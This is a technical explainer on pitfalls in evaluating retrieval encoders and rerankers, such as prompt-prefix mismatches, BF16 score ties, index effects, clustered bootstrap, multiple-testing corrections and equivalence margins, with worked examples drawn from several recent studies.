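Many encoders expect a short instruction or label before the text, such as "query:" or "passage:". When Han trained an encoder on bare queries and then tested it with a 20-token instruction in front of each one, nDCG@10 fell by 8.84 points. A second encoder lost 4.23 points. The mismatch also led to a false finding, which Han retracted. Compressing the weights happened to undo part of the damage, so the compressed model scored higher than the original. Its apparent advantage grew with more training, which made the effect look like a real mechanism.

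The same project later found a less obvious form of this error. The E5 encoder's download contained no prefix settings, so the evaluation code ran it without the prefixes it needs. The code also left out another encoder's document prefix. Correcting both errors moved full-precision scores by up to 1.4 points. For comparison, the largest loss from fine-grained 4-bit weights on any one model and dataset was 1.63 points.

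Truncating documents can lower scores even more. The encoder in *GPUSparse* (2026) accepts up to 256 tokens (word pieces). Cutting documents at 512 characters instead, or about 100 tokens, lowered nDCG@10 on SciFact by 0.082. A paper could describe either version as "truncated to 512", and readers couldn't tell that one of them discarded more than half of the text the model could have processed.

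### How 16-bit scores create ties

Precision can also change a score at the last step, when a reranker turns its output into a probability. Suppose the model's last layer gives a document the number z, and the reranker converts it to 1/(1+e^(−z)). Here are four candidates for a query that has two relevant documents.

| Stored position | Relevant? | z | Probability in 32 bits | Probability in BF16 |
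|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 7.3125 | 0.99933 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 7.1250 | 0.99920 | 1 |
| 3 | No | 7.5625 | 0.99948 | 1 |
| 4 | No | 7.2500 | 0.99929 | 1 |

BF16 is a 16-bit number format, popular because it saves memory and time. It keeps only eight significant binary digits, so its values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. The nearest value below 1 is 0.99609, and any probability above about 0.998 rounds up to 1. The four values of z still differ in BF16, but the last conversion makes the probabilities equal.

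The software must then put four tied documents in some order, and it often keeps the order in which the dataset stores them. In this example, that order puts both relevant documents first, for a perfect nDCG@10 of 1.000. Ranking by the 32-bit probabilities puts them second and fourth, for an nDCG@10 of 0.651.

The two relevant documents could occupy six pairs of ranks, all equally likely if the order of the tie is random.

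| Ranks of the relevant documents | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.000 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.920 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.877 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.693 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.651 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.571 |
| Average | 0.785 |

There is no need to list every order. If r of the g tied documents are relevant, each of the ranks they share holds a relevant document with probability r/g. The expected DCG from the tie is therefore

$$\frac{r}{g}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

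where the sum covers the ranks in the top ten that the tied documents occupy. In the example this is ½ × 2.562, or 1.281, and dividing by the ideal 1.631 gives 0.785.

Suppose a second reranker has no ties and puts the relevant documents at ranks 1 and 3, for a score of 0.920. That is lower than the 1.000 the first reranker gets if the software keeps the stored order, but higher than the first reranker's average over all orders and its 32-bit score.

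### A reversal between two real rerankers

*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of reversal on 717 English queries with 100 candidates each. For one query, more than 20 candidates had one of the two highest BF16 scores. The table gives nDCG@10 in points for two rerankers.

| Calculation | Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | gte reranker |
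|---|---|---|
| BF16, ties in stored order | 75.04 | 74.48 |
| BF16, averaged over all orders of tied documents | 68.38 | 74.22 |
| BF16 model, final score in 32 bits, remaining ties averaged | 73.35 | 74.34 |
| 32 bits throughout | 73.53 | 74.14 |

Qwen3 appears to win only in the first row. Its best and worst possible scores under different tie orders were 25.6 points apart on average, compared with 1.0 for gte. A gap of about one point on 717 queries could be due to the choice of queries, but the change of winner came entirely from how the software handled ties.

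Breaking ties by stored order can inflate scores, because datasets often list relevant documents first. In AskUbuntu, another dataset that Yang and colleagues tested, every relevant candidate came before every irrelevant one, so a reranker that gave all candidates the same score would get a perfect result.

False ties can also change which model scores higher. On ten other datasets, Qwen3 scored 47.51 and gte 46.72 with 32-bit arithmetic. In BF16, with scores averaged over the possible orders of tied results, Qwen3 scored 46.24 and gte 46.62.

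Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to convert the model's last outputs to 32 bits just before the final calculation, which usually takes one line of code and hardly any time. This conversion can't separate documents whose outputs were already equal in BF16, so rerankers keep a few ties. No measurable uncertainty remained for the two encoders they tested, whose final step is a product of two long vectors. The second is to report the average score over all orders of the tied documents, and the best and worst possible scores.

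The 32-bit calculation recovers most of the ranking that the model would produce without rounding. The average gives the expected score of a BF16 system that orders ties randomly, which for Qwen3 was about five points below what the model could achieve. To compare the models themselves, it is better to use the 32-bit calculation first and then average over any ties that remain.

Batch size, the number of inputs processed together, can also affect scores. Yang and colleagues used 16 and note that at low precision, a different batch size changes a model's output even for identical inputs. This is usually because the hardware adds numbers in a different order, so the rounding errors differ. A model tested in batches of 16 and another tested in batches of 64 are therefore tested under slightly different conditions, even if both run in BF16.

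### Why more queries strengthen the wrong conclusion

If a worse index lowers model A's HotpotQA score by 0.010, that loss is already in A's per-query scores, so every bootstrap resample includes it. Bootstrapping therefore cannot separate the effect of the index from a difference in model quality.

Suppose two encoders are equally good under exact search, but a researcher serves one through exact search and the other through HNSW. HNSW lowers the second encoder's score by 0.010, Lin's average loss for HotpotQA. The table shows how often the 95% interval would exclude zero and favour one of the encoders if the per-query differences had a standard deviation of 0.25.

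| Queries | Standard error | Interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.035 | 6% |
| 300 | 0.014 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 24% |
| 3,000 | 0.005 | 59% |
| 7,405 | 0.003 | 93% |

With 50 queries, the index effect is nearly undetectable. With HotpotQA's 7,405 queries, the researcher would almost always report a significant difference between two equal models. The interval would be a good estimate of the difference between the two systems, but it would be a mistake to attribute that difference to the encoders. Training several models with different seeds wouldn't help, because they would all use the same two indexes.

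In Han's results, storing all of an encoder's weights in 4 bits raised its nDCG@10 on one dataset by 0.88 points, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 1.30. A reader who saw the two versions in a table under different names would have concluded that one was a better model. Over three datasets the average gain was 0.22 points, and the same compression lowered another encoder's score by 1.19 points on one dataset, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.46. Han's largest dataset has 4,392 queries, enough to detect effects of a few tenths of a point, and many serving choices have effects at least that large.

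### What to record

A paper that compares two models should give these details for each of them, along with the corpus version, candidate list and scoring code:

- the exact version of the weights, and the number of bits used to store them
- the precision of the calculations, including the final score, and the batch size, hardware and software versions
- the full text of any prefix or instruction, for queries and for documents
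- the document fields used, the order in which they were joined, and the maximum length in tokens
- the length of the vectors, whether they were truncated or rescaled, and the similarity function
- the precision of the stored vectors, the rounding method, and how many results were rescored with the originals
- the type of index, with M, efConstruction and efSearch or their equivalents, the order of insertion and the number of builds
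- the rule for ordering ties, and how many queries have a tie that could change the score

The evaluation program should save these details itself, since people forget defaults they never set. Han's program stores each encoder's prefix in a file and does not run if the file is missing.

The choice of similarity function can also favour a model. Tateno scores every encoder with both cosine similarity and the plain dot product on each task and reports the higher result. This treats all encoders the same way but slightly inflates their scores, because the function is chosen using the test queries.

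### Running the same model through both pipelines

Records include only the differences that someone thought to write down. A more direct test is to run one model through both pipelines, with the same queries and corpus, and subtract the scores query by query. Because the model is the same, every difference should be zero.

Comparing the ranked lists is a better way to check whether the index or numerical precision has an effect than comparing scores alone, because the lists can differ even where the scores agree. The average score difference can be zero when gains on some queries cancel losses on others. With only 50 queries, the bootstrap interval would easily include zero even if the index changed the score by 0.010.

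Scores can agree closely across different hardware and search engines. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran the same pipeline on an Apple laptop and an ordinary PC laptop, and nDCG@10 matched to three decimals for three search methods at three collection sizes. *GPUSparse* compared its own search engine with an established one, using the same encoder on 13 BEIR datasets. The median gap was 0.0007, and 11 of the 13 gaps were within 0.0016. The largest, 0.0054 on FEVER, remains unexplained. A researcher would have to find its cause before trusting a 0.005 lead on FEVER between two models if each were served by a different one of these engines.

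When the differences aren't zero, comparing the pipelines stage by stage usually locates the problem. If the text that reaches the model differs, the cause is a prefix, a field or the length limit. If the text matches but the vectors don't, the cause is the weights, the precision or the batch size. If the vectors match but the rankings don't, the cause is the index, the similarity function or how ties are broken. Two HNSW indexes built from the same vectors can differ, so this test should use exact search instead.

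The check also gives the size of the serving effect. Write A₁ for model A's score in pipeline 1, A₂ for its score in pipeline 2, and B₂ for model B's score in pipeline 2. Then

$$A_1-B_2=(A_1-A_2)+(A_2-B_2).$$

The first bracket is the effect of serving on model A, and the second is the difference between the models in the same pipeline. On HotpotQA, Lin's encoder scored 0.726 with exact search and about 0.708 with 8-bit vectors and HNSW. If a rival scored 0.716 in the second pipeline, Lin's encoder would lead by 0.010 on its exact-search score but trail by about 0.008 when both models used the second pipeline.

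Each encoder loses a different amount in the same index, so subtracting 0.018 from any other model's lead would be wrong. Ideally, the researcher would run both models through both pipelines. If one is available only as a commercial service, the researcher can still run the other in two or three plausible configurations and report how much its score changes.

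## How published comparisons handle grouped queries and many tests

The plain paired bootstrap treats every query as an independent draw and compares one pair of models on one benchmark. Published comparisons are often more complicated, because a benchmark may include several questions about the same document, and readers may use one results table to make hundreds of comparisons averaged over dozens of datasets.

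### Several queries about one document

*Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* compares ways of splitting long documents into passages before an encoder indexes them. One of its two collections, QASPER, has 4,303 questions about 1,508 research papers, nearly three per paper. If a paper has unusually clear headings, a method that uses headings may do well on all the questions about that paper. Those questions then carry less information than the same number of questions about different papers.

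In an extreme case, a benchmark has 300 queries, three on each of 100 documents, and the three queries on a document always give the same per-query difference. The benchmark then has only 100 independent observations. Resampling single queries makes the standard error too small by a factor of √3, so a 95% interval would exclude zero in about 26% of comparisons between equally good models.

The *cluster bootstrap* avoids this by drawing whole documents.

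```
input:  for each document, the per-query differences d
        resamples

for k = 1 to resamples:
    draw as many documents as there are, with replacement
    result[k] = sum of d over all queries of the drawn documents
              / number of those queries

sort result and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles
```

A document drawn twice contributes all its queries twice. The number of queries varies a little from draw to draw because some documents have more than others.

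With m queries per document and a correlation of r between the differences on the same document, grouping multiplies the variance of the mean difference by about

$$1+(m-1)\,r.$$

The paper states that an ordinary bootstrap on QASPER would overstate the effective sample size about threefold. That figure is the ratio of questions to papers, 2.85, so it assumes r = 1.

The published results suggest that the real effect was much smaller. For each comparison, the paper gives the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the per-query differences. In one QASPER comparison, the mean is 0.0161 and the ratio is 0.11, so the standard deviation is about 0.146 and the plain standard error is about 0.0022. The cluster interval implies a standard error of 0.0024, about 6% larger. A threefold overstatement would have made it about 70% larger. Across the seven comparisons with figures precise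 enough for this calculation, the cluster intervals range from about 8% narrower to 16% wider than the plain ones, give or take a few percentage points for rounding.

Pairing probably explains why grouping mattered so little, because it removes the difficulty a paper's questions pose for both methods and leaves only the tendency of some papers to favour one method. A single model's average still includes that shared difficulty. Mandujano Reyes simulated questions in groups of 8 to 24 and found that the correct standard error of one model's score was 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive one. Resampling documents is still the right default, since nobody knows r in advance and the method requires nothing extra.

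Not every paper with grouped queries resamples whole groups. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) presents five search tasks whose answers share few words with the query. In one task, the query is a snippet of prose and the relevant documents are other snippets by the same author. Its 512 queries come from 64 authors, but the bootstrap resamples single queries. A language model that reranked a pool containing all the right answers beat the best search system by 0.351 nDCG@10, with an interval from 0.325 to 0.377. Even if results for the eight or so queries per author were perfectly correlated, the interval would only widen to about 0.28 to 0.42, which is still well above zero. With a lead of 0.03 on the same task, the wider interval might include zero.

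### Four comparisons fixed in advance

The document-structure study tested eleven ways of preparing and searching the text. With 55 possible pairs, seven measures and three combinations of encoder and reranker, a researcher could run more than a thousand tests on each collection and report the best ones. The researchers instead chose four comparisons, one measure and one encoder before running the experiments, and labelled everything else exploratory.

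The measure is a variant of nDCG@10 that credits each passage for the share of the evidence it adds. The second collection has 951 generated queries about Wikipedia articles.

| Comparison | Wikipedia: difference (95% interval) | QASPER: difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Passages cut at section boundaries, with headings, against fixed-length passages with a generated summary | 0.022 (0.005 to 0.038) | 0.012 (0.006 to 0.018) |
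| Real headings against headings from other documents | 0.010 (0.002 to 0.017) | 0.016 (0.011 to 0.021) |
| Sections marked by the author against sections marked by a language model | 0.013 (0.004 to 0.023) | 0.001 (−0.002 to 0.004) |
| Choosing sections first, then passages, against searching all passages | −0.033 (−0.044 to −0.022) | −0.015 (−0.019 to −0.010) |

The second comparison is a placebo test that uses headings borrowed from other documents. Any text in front of a passage changes its vector, so an improvement from headings could come from the extra words alone. The borrowed headings have the same format and length as the real ones but don't describe the passage, and they did worse on both collections.

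These gains are small, at most 0.022, and the mean differences are between 1% and 17% of the standard deviation of the per-query differences. Seven of the eight are still statistically significant, and three of the four comparisons agree across two very different collections. The third comparison does not, and a study of Wikipedia alone would probably have reported the advantage of authors' sections as a general result.

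### Correcting for many tests

Over 20 independent tests at the 5% level, each comparing two equally good models, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

Tests in a results table usually aren't independent, because the same models and queries appear in many of them. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, the six pairwise tests produced at least one false finding in 19% of trials, compared with the 26% expected if the tests were independent. The 19% rate is still nearly four times the intended 5%.

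The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. The *Holm correction* gives the same protection and finds more real differences. With four tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 4, the next smallest by 3, and so on. An adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it. Here are four constructed p-values.

| p-value | Multiplier | Product | Holm-adjusted |
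|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.015 | 3 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 0.040 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.060 |

All four p-values are below 0.05 before correction. Two remain significant under Holm, and only the first would remain significant under Bonferroni. Holm raises the last p-value to 0.060 because the test before it was not significant. If the individual p-values are valid, both corrections keep the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, however the tests depend on one another.

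The document-structure study applied the Holm correction separately to the four comparisons on each collection. Treating all eight as one family would raise the largest of the significant p-values from 0.017 to about 0.026, so the conclusions would not change. They do assume that the researchers fixed the four comparisons beforehand, because correcting for four tests offers little protection if someone picked those four from a thousand.

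Correction can also change a ranking. Of the five significant differences among Mandujano Reyes's six language models, only three survived either correction.

### Mixed models for many models at once

A *mixed model* is a regression that analyses all the scores together. It estimates a fixed effect for each search model and treats the groups of queries, and the queries within them, as random draws. The analysis starts with one overall test of whether the search models differ at all, followed by pairwise comparisons corrected for multiple testing. This approach suits benchmarks with many search models and with query groups of unequal size.

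A regression that leaves out the effect of each query loses the benefit of pairing, with no obvious sign of a problem. Mandujano Reyes first included only an effect for each subject category, and the standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157, about what an unpaired analysis gives. Adding the query effect lowered it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a direct paired test.

The document-structure study's secondary analysis has the same flaw, because its mixed model includes an effect for each document but none for each query. On Wikipedia it detected only the largest of the four differences, while the cluster bootstrap detected all four. The researchers explain the flaw and report the analysis anyway because they had committed to it in their plan. A reader who gave the two methods equal weight would wrongly conclude that three of the findings were fragile.

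### Averages over several datasets

Gruber tested 31 systems on 35 test sets in six families and reports two overall averages. The *set mean* weights every test set equally. The *family mean* averages the sets within each family, then averages the six results. Perplexity Decider v1.3, which picks passages by answering a multiple-choice question, ranks first by the set mean and fourth by the family mean. Voyage Rerank 3, a commercial reranker, ranks sixth by the set mean and first by the family mean.

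| Family | Sets | Perplexity minus Voyage | Weight in family mean | Weight in set mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages (TREC DL) | 2 | −0.030 | 17% | 6% |
| BEIR | 8 | −0.014 | 17% | 23% |
| Reasoning-heavy queries (BRIGHT) | 12 | 0.030 | 17% | 34% |
| Long German documents | 8 | 0.023 | 17% | 23% |
| Chunks of 2,000 tokens | 3 | 0.001 | 17% | 9% |
| Full news articles | 2 | −0.021 | 17% | 6% |
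| Overall difference | 35 | | −0.002 | 0.009 |

Neither average is more correct. BRIGHT has a third of the weight in the set mean only because its creators divided it into twelve parts. For someone choosing a reranker for web passages, the first row is the most relevant.

To bootstrap such an average, Gruber resamples the queries within each set, calculates the mean difference for each, and then averages these with the same weights as in the table. Every set keeps its number of queries and its weight on every draw. If set $j$ has weight $w_j$, $n_j$ queries and a standard deviation $s_j$ of its per-query differences, the variance of the overall difference is

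$$\sum_j w_j^2\,\frac{s_j^2}{n_j}.$$

Small datasets can dominate this sum. Suppose two equally weighted datasets each have a standard deviation of 0.2, but one has 50 queries and the other 5,000. The overall standard error is 0.014, nearly all of it from the smaller dataset. Drawing from the combined list of 5,050 queries would give a standard error of 0.003, but for an average that gives the larger dataset 99% of the weight instead of half.

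The formula also assumes that the sets have different queries. In Gruber's study, 17 of the 35 sets share queries with others, for example because the same German queries appear with several candidate lists. Three collections supply about a fifth of the distinct queries but account for 54% of the weight in the family mean. Gruber acknowledges that the intervals are therefore too narrow. A cluster bootstrap corrects this by resampling each query together with its results from every set where it appears. Gruber did this for one close comparison, and the interval widened from 0.007–0.015 to 0.006–0.015.

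### When the datasets are themselves a sample

Resampling only queries treats the 35 datasets as fixed, so the interval describes how the systems would compare on new queries from those datasets. Readers often want to know which system would do better on a new kind of search. In that case the datasets are a sample too, and the interval should also reflect how much the difference between the systems varies across datasets.

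The six families give a rough idea of its size. The differences between Perplexity and Voyage in the table have a standard deviation of 0.024, and a t interval on their mean runs from −0.027 to 0.024. Gruber's intervals on differences in the family mean extend only about 0.005 on either side. More queries per dataset would hardly narrow the t interval, because most of its width comes from having only six families.

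With many datasets, one can instead bootstrap in two steps, drawing datasets first and then queries within each. The 35 sets shouldn't be treated as independent draws, because the twelve parts of BRIGHT resemble one another. The benchmarks also aren't a random sample, so even the wider interval from the two-step bootstrap is only a guide to how far results might carry over to other datasets.

### Thresholds and the best of 31 systems

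Gruber makes no formal correction for multiple tests, although 31 systems form 465 pairs. The rule that a significant difference must be at least 0.01 gives some protection. On the family mean, 0.01 is roughly four standard errors, so few false findings would pass. On a single family, 0.01 can be far fewer standard errors.

The two web-passage sets have 97 queries in total. Microsoft Decision 1 has the highest score on them and leads Voyage Rerank 3 by 0.024, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.049. That interval implies a p-value of about 0.045, and correcting for even two tests would raise it above 0.05. The highest score among 31 systems is also probably due partly to chance in the selection of queries, just as the best result from several training runs is probably due partly to chance in training. Gruber advises caution about any single interval that barely excludes zero.

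### Forty queries, five queries and one

A small benchmark can establish a large difference. In one *OBLIQ-Bench* task, which has only 40 queries, systems search for conversations in which a chatbot makes a particular kind of mistake. The language model that reranked a pool containing the right answers scored 0.332 higher than the best search system, with an interval from 0.231 to 0.436. It did better on 28 queries and worse on three. Bootstrap intervals are slightly too narrow at this sample size, but not by enough to affect a difference this large.

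Comparing the search systems with one another is much harder. The best scored 0.066 and an ordinary encoder, Gemini-Embedding-2, scored 0.057. If their per-query differences had a standard deviation of 0.1, the 0.009 gap would be about half a standard error, and detecting it reliably would take nearly 1,000 queries. Tchuindjo and colleagues also warn that the small number of queries limits comparisons between similar systems.

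*Comparing Retrieval Methods for Academic Advisor Discovery* (Subedi, 2026) compares ways to rank 768 computer science professors by how well they match an applicant's research interests. Subedi started with a single query, labelled 67 of the professors for it, and bootstrapped by resampling those 67.

Such an interval can show how much the score depends on which people received labels, but not how the methods would do for another applicant, because one query contains no information about variation between queries. That variation can be large. In Subedi's later results, a simple count of shared words scored 0.211 on the first query and 0.716 on the second, where it beat every other method.

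The interval also has a problem. The encoder scored 0.593 on the first query, but its bootstrap scores average only 0.379, with a 95% interval from 0.076 to 0.593. For four of the other five methods, the bootstrap average is also about 64% of the observed score. A resample of 67 people leaves out about 36% of them, and the most likely explanation is that the program treated everyone left out as irrelevant. Drawing a relevant person twice gives no extra credit, so the bootstrap scores can rarely exceed the observed score. Comparing the bootstrap average with the observed score is a quick way to catch this kind of mistake.

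Subedi then added four more queries and reported that TF-IDF, a word-matching formula, was significantly worse than four other methods, with p < 0.001 even after a Bonferroni correction for 15 pairs. Five queries are too few to support a p-value that small. TF-IDF lost to each of the four methods on all five queries, so it also loses in every possible bootstrap resample, which makes the bootstrap p-value zero. A permutation test on five queries can't give a p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625. A paired t test gives about 0.009 for the clearest of the four differences, or 0.14 after the same correction. These data don't establish that TF-IDF is the weakest method, though it may well be.

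### No difference found, or shown to be equivalent

A result that isn't significant can mean that two models are nearly equal or that the test was too imprecise to tell them apart. Subedi notes that the lack of significant differences on the first query doesn't mean the methods perform equally.

To show that two models are equivalent, a researcher chooses an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The models count as equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lies within the margin. A 90% interval is enough for a test at the 5% level because the test rules out a difference beyond each end of the margin separately. A 95% interval is therefore slightly stricter than necessary.

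Here are three small differences judged against a margin of 0.01 in either direction.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Equivalent within 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections marked by the author or by a language model, QASPER | 0.001 | −0.002 to 0.004 | Yes |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 and Google's semantic ranker, 14 test sets | 0.004 | −0.004 to 0.013 | Not shown |
| Gemini Decision 1 with ordered or shuffled candidates, LeetCode | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.018 | Not shown |

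Under Gruber's rule, all three pairs would count as "level", because the only criterion is an observed difference of 0.004 or less. The label is reasonable for nearly equal scores, but the rule isn't an equivalence test. Gruber also writes that Gemini Decision 1 doesn't depend on the order of its candidates, although the LeetCode interval includes a loss of 0.024. The paper's later phrase, "no measurable dependence", fits the evidence better.

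A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. For example, if the margin is 0.01, an interval from 0.001 to 0.005 excludes zero but lies entirely within the margin.

Researchers must set the equivalence margin before seeing the results, or they could choose one wide enough to contain the interval. The margin also determines how many queries the test needs. If the per-query differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, a 95% interval extends 0.017 either side of the mean on 300 queries, so a benchmark the size of SciFact is too small to show equivalence within 0.01. That would take more than 860 queries even if the observed difference were zero.
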